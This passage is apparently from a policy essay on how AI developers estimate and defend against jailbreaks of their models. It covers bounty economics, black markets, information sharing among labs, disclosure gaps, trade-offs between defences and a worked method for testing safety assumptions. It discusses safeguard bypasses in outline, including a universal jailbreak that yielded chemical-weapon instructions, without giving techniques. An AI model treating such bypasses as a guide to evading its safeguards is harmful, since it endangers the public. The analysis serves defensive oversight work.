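Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in an early programme, and up to $25,000 in the one it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) also offered a top reward of $25,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). It now offers much more for some other flaws, up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional security findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

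A $50,000 reward can go unclaimed even if a jailbreak would cost less than $50,000 to find, because people decide whether to try based on what they expect to earn. Someone who could make $150 an hour elsewhere, and who has a 50% chance of winning, can justify only about 170 hours of work. If ten equally good people compete for a reward that one of them is sure to win, and only the first to succeed gets paid, each can justify about 33 hours. To make 1,000 hours worthwhile for someone with a 50% chance, the reward would have to be $300,000. That is the total prize money in a contest for jailbreaking leading companies' models that Kahn (2026) describes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

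Many people who enter jailbreak challenges don't seem to do it for the money. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned $55,000 in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025. That is roughly $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that all participants spent. Even a claimed reward is therefore a poor measure of what an attack costs.

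People may also have found a jailbreak and decided not to report it. According to AI Frontiers, the main bounty programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work without seeing how the company will grade it. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. These terms seem to keep some skilled people away, and anyone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the reward has another reason not to report it.

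Black-market prices for jailbreaks could give a developer information that bounties miss. If the price of jailbreaks for one model rises after an update, the update may have made them harder to find. But the price could also have risen because the model became more useful to criminals, and some of the jailbreaks on sale are fake.

A paid reward is better evidence than an unclaimed one because it proves that a jailbreak exists and that someone outside the company could find it. Developers would learn more from unclaimed rewards if they recorded how many people tried, for how long, and why others declined to take part.

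Many companies don't have even this source of evidence. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy. According to an AI Frontiers article, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

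An inbox for reports doesn't solve this by itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed bounties for reporting safeguard bypasses. According to Professional Security, the two agencies also warn that companies need procedures to handle the reports properly.

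### Sharing what others have seen

A jailbreak that is new to one developer may be familiar to another. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information about such threats through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members share information about possible attackers and about models' weaknesses and dangerous abilities. They may use what they receive only for safety and security.

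Sharing works best against attackers who use several companies' models. If an attacker uses all six members' models and each company has an independent 20% chance of noticing, there is a 74% chance that at least one does and can warn the others. The benefit is smaller if an attacker who can hide from one company can hide from all of them. It disappears if the attacker uses only one company's model or an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

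*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that Forum members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges helped. A shared collection is also a valuable target for thieves.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so might lead to penalties or lawsuits, so it wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory reports to governments. This concern is reasonable, but the separation also suits companies that would rather keep their failures from regulators and the public. AI Frontiers asks the members to publish how much they use the channel, which would answer part of this objection without revealing any jailbreak.

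The US government opened a clearing house in July 2026. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury runs it to collect software flaws found with AI and get them fixed before attackers use them. It doesn't collect ways past a model's safeguards. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had promised too much but expected the clearing house to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

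A clearing house for jailbreaks is at an earlier stage. In the same month, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, the centre that published the Inception jailbreak. AI Frontiers proposes going further, with an independent body that would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and let the finder publish after a delay. This body could also count how often outsiders find serious jailbreaks and how long companies take to fix them, numbers that nobody outside the companies has now.

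### Defences that work without a good estimate

All these methods depend on somebody finding the attack. A developer can also choose defences that limit the damage from attacks nobody foresaw, but most of them make the system worse for honest users.

| Measure | How it limits unforeseen attacks | What it has cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wider blocking margin | Even a disguised request has to look clearly harmless | Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch |
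| Identity checks | People without approval can't use the most dangerous abilities | In August, biologists were still waiting for full access to Fable 5 |
| Staged release | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model | About two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |
| Fast patching | A jailbreak stops working soon after the developer notices it | The patch for Amazon's method flagged more harmless coding requests |
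| Withdrawal | Nobody can use a jailbreak on a model that is offline | Customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks |

The best figures are for blocking margins and come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Two months after launch, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology classifier, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so a wide margin let everyone except biologists use it sooner. Tech Jack Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the weaker model, but that average doesn't show how often the switch affected people who regularly ask about viruses.

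Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but Anthropic could check only the kinds of request it knew about. The old margin may also have stopped disguised requests that nobody had thought to test, so we don't know how much protection users lost in exchange for fewer false alarms.

With identity checks and staged release, a developer relies less on its classifiers and more on its judgement of people. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, including Apple and Microsoft, for defensive work. A few contractors still gained access with an API key. A developer also learns little about attackers from a limited release, because the approved users aren't trying to misuse the model.

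Patches for AI systems are often less satisfactory than patches for ordinary software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they may close a hole only partly and make the system more expensive or less useful. A developer also can't patch a jailbreak until someone notices it. If a developer takes 60 days to notice a jailbreak and 10 days to fix it, attackers have 70 days to use it. Cutting the repair time to one day leaves them 61 days, while cutting the detection time to 30 days leaves them 40. Many developers would therefore do better to spend money on detection than on faster repairs.

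Withdrawing a model is the most complete remedy but also the hardest to use. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 only by cutting off every user. A developer that could switch off only a model's hacking abilities, or only the accounts of unverified users, would probably act sooner on weak evidence.

Shah and colleagues also suggest using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This approach depends least on knowing the attacker, since a repaired power grid is harder to hack whether the attacker uses a jailbreak, a stolen model or no AI at all. Repairs can't replace safeguards, because some harms have no comparable fix and the owners of vulnerable systems may be slow to act.

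### Writing the assumptions down

Every combination of these measures still rests on guesses about attackers. Shah and colleagues advise developers to identify the key assumptions in their safety argument and check them for flaws. A developer can make an assumption easier to test by giving it a deadline, a probability and an observation that would prove it wrong. The invented entry below is about how quickly a company notices jailbreaks.

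| Part of the entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Between January and June, no outsider will use a universal jailbreak of our hacking classifiers for more than 14 days before we notice |
| Probability | 80% |
| Refuting observation | Whenever we confirm a universal jailbreak, we search 30 days of stored conversations. The search finds that somebody other than a tester used it for more than 14 days |
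| What depends on it | Our risk estimate allows for 14 days of unnoticed use |
| Revision | Within three days, we recalculate the risk with 60 days of unnoticed use. If it is above our threshold, we restrict hacking help to verified users until it falls below |

The overall 80% combines two possibilities. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that its detection is good, in which case it has a 10% chance of missing a jailbreak for more than 14 days in any half-year. If its detection is poor, that chance is 60%. The overall chance of such a miss is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of avoiding one.

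In April, a researcher reports a universal jailbreak. The company searches its archive and finds that an unrelated account had been using it for 23 days. The assumption has failed, so the company recalculates the risk and, if necessary, restricts access. It also lowers its estimate of the chance that its detection is good from 80% to 40%, because a long miss is much more likely if detection is poor (60%) than if it is good (10%). The chance of another long miss in the next half-year is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60%, or 40%. If the company makes the same assumption for July to December, it should assign that assumption a probability of 60% instead of 80%.

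A half-year without a report doesn't show that no long miss occurred, because the company searches its archive only when a jailbreak comes to light. It should leave the probability for the next half-year at about 80% unless it has found some jailbreaks and searched the archive for them. Even if it had known that no long miss occurred, the probability would have risen only to 85%. With a 30-day archive, it also can't tell 40 days of unnoticed use from 400.

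Deciding on the revision in advance makes it harder to explain the observation away when a release is at stake. The company could also let someone outside the product team decide whether the observation has occurred. This takes little staff time, but the company's lawyers may object. AI Frontiers quotes a warning from legal scholars that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Companies may therefore keep their assumptions vague unless regulators require them to be specific or the law protects honest records.

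One entry can't show whether a developer is generally too optimistic, since an assumption given an 80% chance of holding should fail one time in five. Of 20 independent assumptions given that chance, about 16 should hold. If only 11 do, the developer was very probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated developer would see 11 or fewer hold only about 1% of the time.
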